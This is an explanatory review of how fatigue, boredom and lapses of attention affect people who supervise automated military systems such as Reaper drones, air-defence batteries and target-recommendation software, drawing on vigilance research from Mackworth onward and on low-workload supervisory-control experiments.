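# Fatigue, boredom and loss of attention in people who supervise autonomous military systems

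## What the person watching an automated weapon does

Many military aircraft and weapons now operate mostly under computer control while a person watches. A drone follows its route on autopilot, a missile-defence computer tracks incoming objects and can launch interceptors at them, and targeting software searches imagery for things to attack. Armed forces keep someone at a screen to check the machine, approve what it is about to do, or take over if it fails. That person has to stay attentive through long periods when little happens or through many near-identical decisions, and people are not very good at either. Psychologists have studied the problem since the Second World War, when British radar observers kept missing submarines.

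Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A computer runs the system, and a human operator sets its goals, monitors it and occasionally intervenes. In 1970 the American engineer Thomas Sheridan described the shift from active to supervisory control, as the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. Drone pilots exercise supervisory control when they click a series of points on a map and leave the autopilot to fly between them, but not when they steer with a stick.

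### The drone crew

The best-documented job of this sort is flying a remotely piloted aircraft, a large military drone with its crew on the ground. The main American type is the MQ-9 Reaper. Its basic crew is a rated pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted crew member, who operates the sensors and guides the weapons (Glynn, 2026, *MQ-9 Reapers fly training missions at Creech AFB*). A separate team near the runway used to fly each take-off and landing by hand. The aircraft now takes off and lands automatically. An ordinary crew can oversee this by satellite from anywhere in the world (Nieberg, 2026, *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*).

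The crew's workload depends on the mission and each person's role. *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems* (Sibley, Coyne and Morrison, 2014) described a typical American team of three: a mission commander, a vehicle operator who navigates and checks the aircraft's health, and a payload operator who runs the sensors. When the drone circles over a place of interest, the vehicle operator may not need to touch the controls, while the payload operator is probably moving the camera between objects the whole time. On a mapping flight, the whole crew may be nearly idle once the aircraft is up. Supporting troops under fire or releasing a weapon keeps everyone busy. The military assigned the same number of people to all of these missions, largely out of concern about emergencies.

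A Reaper can stay in the air far longer than a crew can stay at the controls. O'Shea (2026), in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*, describes a squadron in Nevada that works around the clock, all year, on sorties that can last more than 20 hours. An older account, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force RPA Pilots Facing Intense Ops Tempo, Long Road to Dwell*, describes three shifts a day, with each person flying for at most eight hours. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported shifts of up to 12 hours on the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, and a former special operations pilot described 12-hour days in Reaper squadrons in War on the Rocks' *Forever Deployed*. These figures may not conflict, since a duty day can include briefings and desk work as well as time at the controls.

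It is harder to say how often the crew must act. In a simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one person supervised four drones for four hours, and the task required input only 5 percent of the time, MIT News reported. The researchers designed the task to be dull, so the figure suggests what a quiet watch can be like but is not an average for serving crews.

### The air-defence crew and the target reviewer

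An air-defence battery is a group of missile launchers with a radar and a control post. In a system such as the American Patriot, the radar finds and tracks objects in the sky, and a computer classifies them, ranks them by the danger they pose and works out when to fire. The crew watches the display, compares the computer's classification with information from other sources, and decides whether to let the system fire.

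A crew can supervise an automated weapon in two ways. Under management by consent, the system acts only after the operator approves, as when the computer recommends a launch and someone must press a button to fire. Under management by exception, the system acts unless the operator stops it, as when a battery in automatic mode fires on any track that meets its criteria. If the operator's attention drifts, the launch comes late or never under management by consent, while under management by exception the system carries out the computer's choice even if it is wrong.

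A battery on alert needs someone at the console day and night, so crews rotate, and the length of a watch depends on how many qualified people the unit has. Weeks can pass without a launch, but in wartime a crew guarding a targeted city, airfield or oil facility is more likely to have too much to do than too little. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* described thousands of large Iranian drones falling on such places in the Middle East within a few weeks.

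A person who reviews targets proposed by software is seldom idle, because every proposal needs a decision and the software largely sets the pace. The software searches drone video, satellite pictures or intercepted signals and marks objects or people as possible targets. The reviewer looks at the supporting evidence, then approves the proposal, rejects it or passes it to someone more senior. The shift is like any other in a headquarters that runs through the night.

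The main danger in this job is that checking becomes a formality. Researchers use the term automation bias when people rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of an alert, instead of checking the evidence themselves. For example, a reviewer might approve a building as a target because the software marked it, without opening the imagery. Automation complacency means checking less often than the software's error rate warrants, as when a reviewer who has seen fifty good proposals in a row starts opening the imagery for only one in ten. People also speak loosely of being on "mental autopilot", meaning that they respond by habit.

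Most research on sustained attention has used simple laboratory tasks rather than weapons or drones. In an example from the National Academies, a participant has to spot an occasional brighter flash in a series of dimmer ones. The results apply most directly to someone watching for rare events and less well to someone working through a queue.

### Workload, boredom and three kinds of fatigue

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. A sensor operator who follows a car through traffic while answering questions from troops has a much higher workload than the pilot beside her, whose aircraft is circling on autopilot. Researchers measure workload by asking people to rate it, by observing how well they perform, or by taking physical measurements such as pupil size. Sibley and colleagues note that the pupil widens as mental effort rises.

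A simpler measure is utilization, the share of time an operator spends acting on the system. It excludes time spent only watching. A pilot who watches the instruments for an hour without touching them has a utilization of zero, though most pilots would count watching as work. Underload occurs when demand falls so low that the operator disengages.

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged but being unable to engage with the task. Mary Cummings, who led the MIT research, gave MIT News the example of keeping a drone over a house and waiting for someone to enter or leave. An operator can be bored without being tired, even after nine hours of sleep.

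Fatigue comes in three forms that are easy to confuse because all of them feel like tiredness:

- Active fatigue follows prolonged high demand. A sensor operator has it after tracking several moving people for hours.
- Passive fatigue is disengagement after prolonged monitoring with little to do. A pilot has it in the sixth hour of an uneventful orbit.
- Sleep-related fatigue comes from lost sleep or from working against the body clock, as on the third night shift in a row.

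An operator can have more than one of the three at once. Round-the-clock work adds sleep-related fatigue to whatever the task itself causes. Creech Air Force Base's *Reaper Smoke 2026 draws dozens of total and joint force RPA crews* quotes a Reaper sensor operator who called 24-hour operations "very draining on the psyche", which could describe all three. The distinction matters in practice because a well-rested pilot of a circling drone still has little to do.

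### Mackworth's clock

The research began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers were searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which showed up as small blips on a screen. The observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he set out to find how long a radar watch should be.

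Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a test Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved the same distance every second around a plain white surface. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. Some participants did this for one hour, some for two hours without a pause, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

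When Mackworth had people watch a clock for signals, their performance dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of the session. A break restored it completely. He also tried other ways to keep people alert. He told one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then expect more signals, but this warning made no difference. Another group had to listen for a telephone while watching the clock. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder.

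As a watch goes on, people detect fewer signals or respond more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and its size is easy to exaggerate. According to the National Academies, accuracy in Mackworth's data fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. A historical review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from roughly 85 percent to 75 percent; in the others, they started near 70 percent and ended a little above 50. These observers missed many signals, some from the start, but they kept doing the task. Researchers still disagree about whether such people see less, report less or look away.

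Mackworth's clock test is a rough stand-in for watching a drone screen or an air-defence console. His signals came 36 times an hour, whereas a drone crew may wait a whole shift for one event that matters. The National Academies found that people detect signals less reliably when they are rarer, which would make the real job harder than the test. On the other hand, crews talk to each other, read messages and can ask for a break, and Mackworth's results suggest that breaks and interruptions help. The laboratory results therefore show that operators are prone to losing attention over time, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real crew will miss something.

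### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s, computers ran much of the work in chemical plants, power stations and airliners. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this had unintentionally made the operator's job harder. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

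Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the machine may have become a novice again. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also have to act on very little information about the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in at once has no time to do this.

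Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for more than about half an hour a source on which very little happens. That overstates the figures above, which show detection declining after half an hour but not collapsing. She argues more convincingly that if people cannot watch for rare faults, an alarm must do it, and then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

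She also pointed out that engineers install a computer to make a decision because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can. The person therefore cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Someone reviewing targets with software that has combined thousands of images and signals may be able to do no more than this, unless the software also displays its evidence in a form that a person can examine in the time available.

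Bainbridge described a job of pure monitoring as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire the abilities it requires. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. She ran no experiment for the paper and relied on other people's studies, most of them about industrial plants. Some of those studies support a more hopeful view. In one preliminary survey, operators whose process was easy to control had less stress and better health, whether they controlled it manually or had adequate automatic equipment.

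The Reaper is a recent example of the skill problem. The 11th Attack Squadron used to teach crews to take off and land by hand. It flew its last such sorties in May 2025, and one member told O'Shea it was sad to see a carefully honed skill "thrust aside". Automatic landing may well be safer on an ordinary day. If Bainbridge is right, the harm will appear only if the system fails when few crews remember how to land without it.

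### Long quiet, then an emergency

Automation handles the ordinary parts of a mission, so the parts left for the operator are rare and difficult. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) apply this reasoning to a highly automated warship. The crew would most need to step in during an enemy attack or after battle damage. An operator who was out of practice and had not followed events would have to take over at short notice, in a situation too complex for the automation. Frizell and Weir advise designers to avoid, where possible, having a person monitor a machine that is in control. They did not test this engineering judgement, but the same reasoning applies to an air-defence battery in automatic mode.

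The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper lost in August 2025 shows how suddenly a crew may have to act after hours of routine flight. The aircraft had flown normally for 18 hours and 40 minutes and was returning to base when its engine failed without warning. The sensor operator had been in the control station for eight hours. A second pilot had just taken over so that the first could go to the toilet, and had only a changeover briefing to go on. Within five seconds the aircraft's own system tried to restart the engine. Seven minutes after the failure the crew was attempting a manual restart, and it then had to choose open ground for a forced landing. The investigators traced the failure to a chafed wire in the fuel control unit and found that the crew had followed its checklists, so better attention would not have saved the aircraft.

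### More automation and more aircraft

Automation can replace one kind of fatigue with another. The 11th Attack Squadron used to start aircraft, taxi them and take off, all by hand, before passing them to another unit. Once take-off and landing became automatic, it moved to combat sorties of 20 hours or more, around the clock. Nobody has published measurements of the squadron's fatigue before and after, but the change in duties suggests less active fatigue from manual flying and more passive and sleep-related fatigue. In 2014, Sibley and colleagues predicted that fatigue would become a growing problem as drone operators turned into monitors.

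Giving more vehicles to an operator who has little to do is an obvious step for armed forces. In December 2023 a single American crew controlled three Reapers at once in a demonstration in New Mexico (European Security & Defence, 2024). An officer in the programme told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aim was "a crew or a single operator controlling multiple aircraft", possibly of different types. *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles.

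Other countries are also putting one person in charge of several smaller drones. The Ukrainian company Swarmer has had one operator control a scout drone and two bombers in combat and says it has tested swarms of up to 25, The Straits Times reported. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a swarm under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Chinese state television has shown a system that it says lets one person control a fleet. The system's command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, but nobody has independently verified these claims, according to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*.

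A US official involved in the mixed-fleet programme told the department that such software will "cut operator workload". It may do so for each vehicle, but the total workload depends on how many vehicles the operator supervises and how often two of them need help at once. An operator with three quiet aircraft might be less bored than with one, but then have far too much to do if a second engine problem starts during the first. The operator would then move between passive and active fatigue within a single shift. Someone also has to stay awake to watch the aircraft whenever they fly through the night.

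## Theories of why attention fails

An operator who misses a figure beside a road may have failed to see it, seen something and decided not to report it, or been thinking about something else. A count of misses can't distinguish these cases, which is one reason psychologists still have at least eight theories of why attention fails. The proposed causes include too much demand, too little demand, and people shifting their effort, often without noticing, to whatever seems more worthwhile. Most of the evidence for and against these theories depends on a method for telling poor perception from reluctance to report.

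### Seeing less and reporting less

Signal detection theory treats each look at the screen as a decision under uncertainty. A blip gives the operator some evidence that a target is there. Real targets give more evidence on average than clutter, but the ranges overlap, so the operator needs a cutoff and reports only what exceeds it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe four possible outcomes: the operator can report a real target (a hit), miss it, report clutter as a target (a false alarm) or correctly ignore clutter.

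Two numbers summarise how well the operator does. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from targets and the average evidence from clutter. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff. Researchers calculate both from the percentages of hits and false alarms:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It equals 0 for 50 percent, 1.28 for 90 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent. An operator with a d′ of 0 cannot tell targets from clutter at all. A positive c means the operator is cautious and reports a target only when the evidence is strong.

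Suppose an operator starts a watch by detecting 90 percent of targets and raising false alarms on 10 percent of non-targets, and an hour later detects only 75 percent of targets. The explanation for the decline depends on how the false alarm rate has changed over that hour, if at all.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| An hour later, if false alarms fall | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
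| An hour later, if false alarms stay the same | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |

If false alarms have fallen to 5 percent, the operator has mostly become more cautious. Moving the cutoff back to neutral would raise hits to about 88 percent and false alarms to about 12 percent. If false alarms have stayed at 10 percent, the operator has lost much more of the ability to tell targets from clutter. A neutral cutoff would then give about 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms, both clearly worse than at the start.

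A commander can make operators less cautious about reporting targets by telling them how often to expect one, reducing the penalty for a mistaken report or inserting test targets. These measures do not make targets easier to distinguish, so an operator who has lost the ability to tell them apart needs a clearer display, a second sensor or perhaps a rest. Confusing the two problems could be dangerous in air defence, because a crew that can no longer tell aircraft from missiles would make more false identifications if a commander urged it to report more readily.

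"Caution" is also a misleading word for someone who reviews targets proposed by software. If the software is usually right, the rare signal is a bad proposal, and reporting it means rejecting the proposal. A reviewer who becomes more cautious in the statistical sense, meaning less willing to report a signal, therefore rejects fewer proposals and approves more strikes.

### What changes during a watch

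The dispute over sensitivity and caution goes back to 1963. According to the historical review *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter cutoff for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that year that sensitivity fell. Raja Parasuraman later proposed a way to reconcile such results, concluding that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

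A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 42 studies and 138 experimental conditions, cast doubt on such a narrow rule. Sensitivity declined in the great majority of conditions, by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale. But about four-fifths of the conditions had a high event rate, so the average applies better to a person screening a rapid stream of images than to one watching a drone circle.

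Many of these declines in discrimination may also be illusory. Thomson, Besner and Smilek pointed out in 2016 that participants in modern vigilance tasks make very few false alarms. If targets are so distinct that d′ (sensitivity) is 4, and an operator's c (response criterion) rises from 1 to 1.5, hits fall from 84 to 69 percent and false alarms fall from about one in 700 pieces of clutter to one in 4,000. An operator who sees 200 pieces of clutter in each period will probably make no false alarms in either. Recorded hits then fall while recorded false alarms stay the same, as they would if the operator had become worse at telling targets from clutter.

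To test whether a lack of false alarms can make sensitivity seem to decline when it has not, Thomson and his colleagues asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, the names of animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared only targets and lures, people had become more cautious but had not lost sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied that the experiment was unsuited to measuring either change. *The vigilance decrement* supports part of their case, because Thomson's group ignored much of the older literature, but accepts that a lack of false alarms can create the appearance of a decline in sensitivity.

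Researchers now have a better test, which varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it at each strength, producing an S-shaped curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain how to read the curve. A change in the cutoff for reporting a signal moves it sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. If people sometimes stop attending altogether, they can only guess during those lapses, so they miss even some of the most obvious signals and the top of the curve drops.

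The largest recent studies that use these curves suggest that performance declines for reasons other than a loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people and attributed the decline to greater caution and more lapses. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then designed a task to make a loss of sensitivity likely, in which 356 people judged the spacing of small marks in flickering visual noise 40 times a minute. Over time the participants became more cautious, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often, but there was decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also concluded that an earlier study had found a loss of sensitivity because of a mistake in the statistical model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026),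 in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, likewise attributed the decline in a different task to a change in the cutoff.

Gyles and her colleagues used a task closer to instrument monitoring. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings and judged whether they came from a normal or an abnormal source. Lapses increased between the first and last four minutes, but participants also estimated the average reading more precisely, which partly offset the lapses, and overall performance changed little. People who read gauges may therefore hold up better than people who search for faint blips, although a few minutes of testing can't show what happens after several hours.

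One explanation for why people grow more cautious about reporting signals is that they learn how rare the signals are. They start a watch expecting too many, then report less often until their rate of reporting roughly matches the rate of real signals. *The vigilance decrement* cites an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. The account implies that a crew trained on exercises full of targets will report readily at the start of a quiet deployment and much less later, even without fatigue.

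### Depletion of attention

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that monitoring is demanding. Psychologists had long thought it was easy work that people did badly because it failed to stimulate them. According to the paper, an observer has to keep comparing the display with an idea of what a target looks like, without a break, and this uses up limited attentional resources faster than they can recover. If so, performance should fall as the watch goes on, and more steeply when targets are hard to tell from non-targets.

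A good deal of evidence supports the theory that attention fails because people run short of mental resources. People rate vigilance tasks as demanding and finish them more distressed and less engaged than they began, especially when the task is difficult. Grier and colleagues (2003) took such ratings as evidence that depleted resources, not drowsiness, cause observers to fail. Other experiments found steeper declines when the task was harder or when participants had lost sleep. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which accuracy dropped further when people also had to remember locations, as an operator does when tracking several vehicles.

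The weakness of resource theory is that researchers usually infer the resource's depletion from the decline they want to explain. No measure yet shows how much attention an operator has left. The evidence for using blood flow in the brain as an independent measure is mixed. Matthews, in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, reports that the speed of this flow declines as people disengage from a task. But in a study he describes, 151 people supervised a simulated ground robot, and blood-flow speed had almost no correlation with how demanding they found the work. Heart, brain-wave and eye measures also mostly failed to agree with one another.

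Some of Mackworth's participants also improved sharply after a telephone message, without any rest, which should not have been possible if their resources had run out. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal that the brain draws on glycogen, a form of sugar stored in certain brain cells, for short bursts of effort when the reward seems worth it. This might explain both the recoveries and why some studies did not find that low blood sugar harms sustained attention, but the evidence for the proposal is still limited.

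Helton and Russell (2015) argue that depletion theory concerns specific mental processes and not a general store of self-control, so doubts about willpower do not refute it, although critics sometimes treat the two as the same. The 2026 finding by McCarley and colleagues is more damaging, because depletion should have reduced sensitivity in a task as fast and noisy as theirs. A defender could answer that depletion causes lapses instead, but then the theory would lose one of its clearest predictions.

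Researchers disagree about resource theory. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) still calls it the dominant explanation, while *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls it "qualitative and vague".

### Too little to do

In the late 1990s, Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues started from the opposite assumption, that a monotonous task leads people to respond automatically and overlook the one event that needs a different response. In their test, digits appear one after another and the participant presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People who press at a 3 are apparently responding out of habit. *The vigilance decrement* reports that people who described themselves as absent-minded in daily life made more errors on this test.

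The test may measure something other than mindlessness, although it resembles the work of someone who approves a long run of good recommendations and has to stop at a bad one. The digits are easy to tell apart, and a person can press at a 3 because the finger was already moving. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that performance depends partly on the ability to hold back a response. A target reviewer who has to open a file before approving it has more time to catch a mistake.

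Better support for underload comes from experiments that changed the task. Hemmerich and colleagues cite some in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two tasks, and others in which more variety or engagement improved performance. These results are hard to explain if effort simply drains a reserve. However, they do not prove that mindlessness is the cause, since an extra task might instead help by making people more interested.

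Mark Young and Neville Stanton suggested in the early 2000s that attentional capacity itself shrinks when demand is low. In their driving simulator, people with more automation got fewer answers right on a side task for each second they spent looking at it. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) explains that engineers often treat workload as the ratio of the resources a task requires to those a person has available. If Young and Stanton are right, an emergency can overload an operator who would have handled it easily on a busier day. The side-task measure cannot show whether the drivers' capacity had shrunk or they were just not using all of it.

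Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished passive fatigue from active fatigue in 2001. In their theory of passive fatigue, operators withdraw from a task because of boredom as well as low demand. Most of the evidence comes from studies of driving. In simulators, drivers were less alert when they took back control after a period of automated driving.

The distinction between active and passive fatigue suggests that people should perform best under moderate demand. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a recent study in which performance fell under both low and high mental load but held steady in between. Other studies have not always reproduced this result. The idea is also hard to test, because almost any result fits if researchers can decide afterwards which level of demand was moderate.

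### Attention that goes elsewhere

An operator who stops attending to the screen is usually attending to something else. The resource-control theory of Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) incorporates this idea. They assume that attentional resources stay constant throughout a watch and that the mind wanders by default. Keeping it on the task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own thoughts. As this control weakens over time, more of the resources go to daydreams.

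Reports of mind-wandering follow the expected pattern. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* examined 730 people across two studies and linked changes in mind-wandering to changes in performance. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe similar results from Schwartzman and colleagues, who also found smaller declines among people with more interest in the task. But mind-wandering might be a symptom of fatigue from the task rather than the cause of the decline. Hemmerich and her colleagues add that the theory has had little testing and explains only in abstract terms why control weakens.

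A theory must also explain similar declines in animals. *The vigilance decrement* describes experiments in which rats and jumping spiders responded less as a task went on, and caffeine helped both. It is not known whether spiders' minds wander, so part of the explanation may be something simpler, such as a nervous system that responds less to repeated events.

In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that attention shifts because people keep comparing the value of continuing a task with the value of the best alternative, mostly without being aware of it. They do this because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. The task feels like more effort as the alternative becomes more attractive. An operator on an uneventful watch gains almost nothing from each further minute of looking, while a phone or a conversation offers an immediate reward. If the theory is right, rewards for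 watching should restore attention quickly, and tempting alternatives should weaken it.

Research on motivation fits this account fairly well. Rewards can improve vigilance, and Lupiáñez and colleagues report that greater motivation and interest reduced the growing use of other media during a task. A resource theorist can reply that motivated people may use more of a limited supply. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether motivated people's attention declines more later in the watch.

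Looking away may also be sensible if checking takes effort. *Attention when you need* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a person who must decide when a clear look is worth the effort. The best policy is sometimes to look at regular intervals and sometimes to wait until something suggests that a look is worthwhile. Which is better depends mainly on how steeply the effort rises with attention and on whether the person's beliefs between looks come from prior expectations or from new observations. A drone pilot who glances at the engine readings every few minutes may be acting reasonably, provided that nothing important can happen between glances.

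Robert Hockey's 1997 theory of effort regulation says that tired people can either work harder to keep up their standard, which is unpleasant and leaves them strained, or lower the standard. They often protect the most visible part of the job and let other parts slip. A target reviewer might stop opening the second image but still clear the queue on time, so performance measured by speed would look normal. Neubauer and colleagues found that fatigued drivers in a simulator were more likely to switch on the automation. This is consistent with saving effort, though it could also be a safe choice for a tired driver.

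### Boredom as a failure to engage

Boredom may be a result of failing attention as well as a cause of it. In 2012, John Eastwood and colleagues defined boredom as wanting to engage in something but failing to, and added that bored people notice the failure and blame the situation. A sensor operator watching an empty courtyard, for example, blames the job for her restlessness.

Hunter and Eastwood, in *Boredom and Attention*, distinguished a general tendency to be bored from boredom felt in the moment. They concluded that the general tendency may reflect how willing or able a person is to sustain attention, while momentary boredom may result from having trouble sustaining it. If so, asking operators whether they are bored may reveal a lapse in attention only after it has started.

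*Boredom, Technology, and Attention* gives some reason to doubt that standard questionnaires would help armed forces select people who rarely get bored. Undergraduates took from less than one minute to 17 minutes to report boredom during dull activities, and neither kind of questionnaire in the study consistently predicted how soon they would do so. The students' own estimates were more reliable. However, findings from students who can reach for a smartphone may not apply to crews on duty, and applicants for military posts would have an obvious reason to overstate their patience.

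### Sudden stress

Watching can be stressful in itself, but an incoming missile causes a different, more acute stress. J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that strong emotional arousal narrows the range of information a person uses. At first this helps, because people ignore irrelevant details, but as arousal rises further they ignore useful ones too. An air-defence operator under attack might follow the most threatening track closely and fail to notice that another track is transmitting a friendly identification signal.

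The idea has some biological support. The locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem, releases norepinephrine, which regulates arousal. Hemmerich and colleagues explain that performance suffers when activity there is low, because people disengage, and when it is high, because they respond too indiscriminately. An alarm can take an operator from very low to very high arousal within seconds.

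Matthews measured milder stress in 101 students who supervised simulated drones. Under high load, students who felt more distress were less accurate and neglected more tasks. Less engaged students also neglected more tasks, but engagement had no clear link to accuracy. Matthews suggests that distress did harm because the students had to do several tasks at once. However, nobody in the experiment was in danger, and the students may have felt distressed because they were doing badly.

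### Hancock's objection

Peter Hancock has questioned whether the decrement is a property of human attention. He calls it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment, because he thinks experimenters produce it by making people stare at a dull display they did not choose and cannot control. Real crews can talk and take breaks, so they may never face comparable conditions.

Warm and his colleagues argued that the shift to supervisory control recreates laboratory conditions at work, however good the display. Hemmerich and colleagues also argue that the vigilance decrement is real, citing declines during automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

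Hancock may be right that imposed monotony and lack of control cause attention to decline, and Warm may also be right that automated systems impose both. A drone crew watching a courtyard on a 20-hour sortie, for example, did not choose what to watch. Hancock's view offers more hope that redesigning the job would help, since operators with real decisions to make might not decline in the same way.

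### What the theories predict for a supervisor

A break could help under any of these theories, so a successful break is little evidence for one over another. Adding work is a better test. Suppose a pilot watching one quiet drone also has to plan its next route. If attention runs out through use, the extra work should make the pilot worse at spotting faint targets. If the underload theories are right, a moderate amount of extra work should help. In Young and Stanton's version, the extra work would have to start before the emergency to keep the pilot's capacity from shrinking.

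Another test would be to raise the stakes with a believable warning that a target will appear soon. If Kurzban is right, the warning should restore attention at once, without rest, and the effect should fade if no target appears. If resources are low, the warning should help only briefly, and the extra effort should leave the operator less attentive later. Banning phones should also help if Kurzban is right, because it removes a tempting alternative. It would help less if the mind wanders by default, since an operator can daydream without a phone.

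A depleted operator should also have most trouble with faint or ambiguous targets and still notice obvious ones, whereas an operator whose mind has wandered can miss even a large, bright warning. The recent evidence for lapses therefore suggests that a sharper picture will not be enough on a quiet watch, and that the system may need to interrupt the operator. During a raid, the operator is more likely to have too much to attend to, and another alarm could distract them from the one piece of information that would stop a mistaken launch.

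None of the theories can be used to set a safe length for a watch. The early drop and slower decline in Mackworth's data describe a group, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals seldom follow such a curve. Whatever limit is chosen, some people's attention will fail before they reach it, while others could continue safely long after it.

Hockey's theory implies that tired people reviewing a system's recommendations will keep up their pace but examine less evidence for each decision. A fully rested reviewer who learns how rare errors are could show a similar rise in approvals. A commander could distinguish the two causes by inserting proposals known to be bad and recording which evidence the reviewer opened. More frequent examples of errors may help reviewers who still look at the evidence but let doubtful cases through. Reviewers who have stopped looking need fewer cases or more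 time for each.

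## Experiments on long quiet watches

Mackworth's participants had little to do but watch one pointer, whereas a drone crew has several jobs, some help from a computer and usually someone to talk to. To approximate those conditions, researchers have had volunteers supervise simulated drones and missile defences for up to four hours at a time. Attention usually declined, starting within 15 minutes in one experiment and only after about 45 in another. Some volunteers who were distracted for much of the watch still did well.

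### How much of the time people watch

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives the most detailed account of what people do when almost nothing happens. In this MIT experiment, volunteers sat three at a time in a mock control room for four hours. Each supervised four simulated vehicles: a boat, an aeroplane and two helicopters, one of them armed. The vehicles searched a map for targets and then followed them automatically. The volunteer chose areas to search, labelled each target as hostile, unknown or friendly, approved missile launches and answered questions in a chat window. Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group, the software also prompted the volunteer to approve a new plan. Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures spoiled the data from nine. Their average age was 23, and 43 percent had military experience.

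Hart made the job very slow. A vehicle needed almost an hour to cross the map, and the software revealed one of only four targets at the start of each hour so that nobody could find them all early. Each volunteer had a spare screen with internet access and could read, use a phone, eat or talk to the other two. Cameras recorded everyone throughout. Hart's team classified each moment as directed attention (only watching or using the simulation), divided attention (watching it while doing something else, such as eating or chatting) or distraction (not watching it).

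On average, the volunteers gave the simulation their undivided attention 34 percent of the time and divided attention 22 percent of the time. For the other 44 percent they were distracted, mostly by phones, books, email and homework. One slept for nearly half an hour. Undivided attention fell in the second hour and again in the third, then levelled off. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the cameras recorded only where people looked, so a person facing the screen could have been thinking about something else.

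The volunteers also made work for themselves by changing plans and ordering searches that nobody had asked for. The mission required them to act on the system for only 1.9 percent of the time (MIT News reported 5 percent), but they spent an average of 11.4 percent doing so. People whom the software prompted every 10 minutes were no busier than those it prompted every 30. Hart had wanted to compare three levels of low workload, and the extra activity largely defeated the comparison. This behaviour suggests that people with too little to do will look for more, inside the task or outside it.

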